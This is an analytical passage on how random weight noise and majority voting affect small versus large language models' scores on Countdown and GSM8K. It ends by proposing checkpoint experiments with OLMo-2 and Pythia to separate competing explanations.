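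Experiments with weaker noise also indicate that small models are not a separate case. Cendra and colleagues tested the best copy from each random search on new Countdown puzzles. The best copy of the 0.5-billion-weight model gained 6.5 points, more than those of the 1.5- and 3-billion-weight models. At σ = 0.0003, Liang and colleagues found no sign that the number of copies needed to see a benefit depended on model size.

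It's less clear why the same σ does more damage in a small model. The noise isn't obviously larger relative to the signals passing through the network. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which represents each token with 896 numbers, noise with σ = 0.005 in a square weight matrix adds an error of about 0.15 per unit of input. In the 32-billion-weight model, which uses 5,120 numbers, it adds about 0.36 (own calculations). If larger models tolerate the noise better, something else must offset the larger error, such as stronger useful signals, a larger gap between the top logit and the rest, or errors that cancel more completely. Scaling the noise to each model's weights therefore might not disturb every model equally.

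#### Answers that are right or wrong

Pass-or-fail scoring can hide an improvement in a weak model but show the same improvement in a competent one. Suppose an answer needs 20 correct steps, and a random change raises the chance of getting each step right by one percentage point. A model that gets 70% of steps right would go from solving 0.08% of problems to solving 0.11%. A model that gets 95% of steps right would go from 36% to 44% (own calculations).

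Copies are also hard to rank when their scores are near zero. The smallest Qwen2.5 model solves 0.1% of Countdown puzzles, so it would solve an average of 0.2 of the 200 puzzles used to rank its copies (own calculation). Unless some copies are much better than the original, most will tie at zero. A smoother score, such as the probability each copy assigns to a correct solution, would still separate them.

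Models that already score near the maximum have little room to improve. On GSM8K, RandOpt's gain fell from 17.6 points with 1.5 billion weights to 7.3 with 3 billion. As a share of the original model's errors, the gain fell much less, from 43% to 36% (own calculations).

#### The vote

RandOpt's vote makes the jump on Countdown even steeper. The table extends the earlier example, in which 50 independent copies never make the same mistake, so two right answers are enough to win the vote (own calculations).

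| Chance that one copy is right | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 3% | 44% |
| 7% | 87% |
| 10% | 97% |

The original Qwen2.5 models solved 0.1%, 6.7% and 10.0% of the puzzles, from smallest to largest. Voting could therefore produce a large jump between the smallest model and the next, even if noise did not make any single copy more accurate. The actual votes solved 8.4%, 52.7% and 58.4%. The calculation underestimates the result for the smallest model, where selection helps, and overestimates it for the others, whose copies share mistakes.

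In Gan and Isola's results, gains can jump from one model size to the next even without noise in the weights. When they sampled many answers from each original model and took a vote, the smallest model went from 0.1% to 0.3% on Countdown and the 1.5-billion-weight model from 6.7% to 30.8%. PPO and GRPO, which give a single answer, showed no such jump. PPO added 14.7, 20.3 and 25.3 points to the three models, and GRPO added 12.9, 20.8 and 22.6 (own calculations). But ES, which also gives a single answer, improved the smallest model much less than the next one up, so voting cannot be the only reason for the pattern.

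None of this applies to untrained networks. They fail in the signal experiment too, where the difference between trained and untrained weights is real. That experiment used a continuous measure of error, and the noise was adjusted until it had a visible effect.

### Size and length of training

Comparisons between existing models tend to mix the effects of size and training. GPT-2 is smaller than any Qwen2.5 model, and its developers also trained it on far less text. If all the Qwen2.5 models were trained on the same amount of text, the smallest had the most text per weight.

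Longer training can either raise or lower the chance that a random weight change improves a model. It creates the abilities that a small change might bring out, as the OLMo-2-7B checkpoints show. But it can make the weights more sensitive to noise, as Jacob Springer and colleagues found with very long pretraining. With a fixed σ, task experts might therefore become more common during training and then rarer, and the decline could start sooner in a small model.

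Comparing the two versions of OLMo-3-7B also suggests that training matters when model size is fixed. Before noise was added, the instruction-tuned version solved 64.8% of Countdown puzzles and the base version solved 9.8%. RandOpt raised both scores by about 20 points, which removed 57% of the instruction-tuned model's errors but only 23% of the base model's (own calculations). The vote complicates this comparison too, and a single pair of models can't establish a trend.

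### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The clearest test would follow one model through its pretraining. The 15 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B would suit this, because Gröger and colleagues have already measured when a trained shift begins to work on each kind of task. At each checkpoint, researchers would add noise scaled to the size of the weights in each matrix, since weights can grow during training. As a check, they would repeat the test with σ adjusted so that the noise raises the loss on general text by the same amount at every checkpoint. They would score single answers with a smooth measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, and check whether any gains hold on new questions.

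The explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Latent ability | Noise starts to help with each task at about the point where a trained shift starts to work |
| Varied training data | Task experts become more common as the model learns more kinds of text, but stay rare in a matched model trained on narrow data |
| Measurement | The threshold mostly disappears once the noise is matched and the score is smooth |

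A second series could isolate the effect of size. The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and their developers trained them all on the same text in the same order. These models are weak at mathematics, so text classification would be a better task than Countdown.

Another useful test would be to add random biases to the logits at every checkpoint. If the biased copies improved at the same points in training and as often as copies with weight noise, the trend would reflect how easily the model's answers can change for the better, and the region around its weights would need no separate explanation. Nobody appears to have published this combination of tests, although the checkpoints are public and the random search needs no training.
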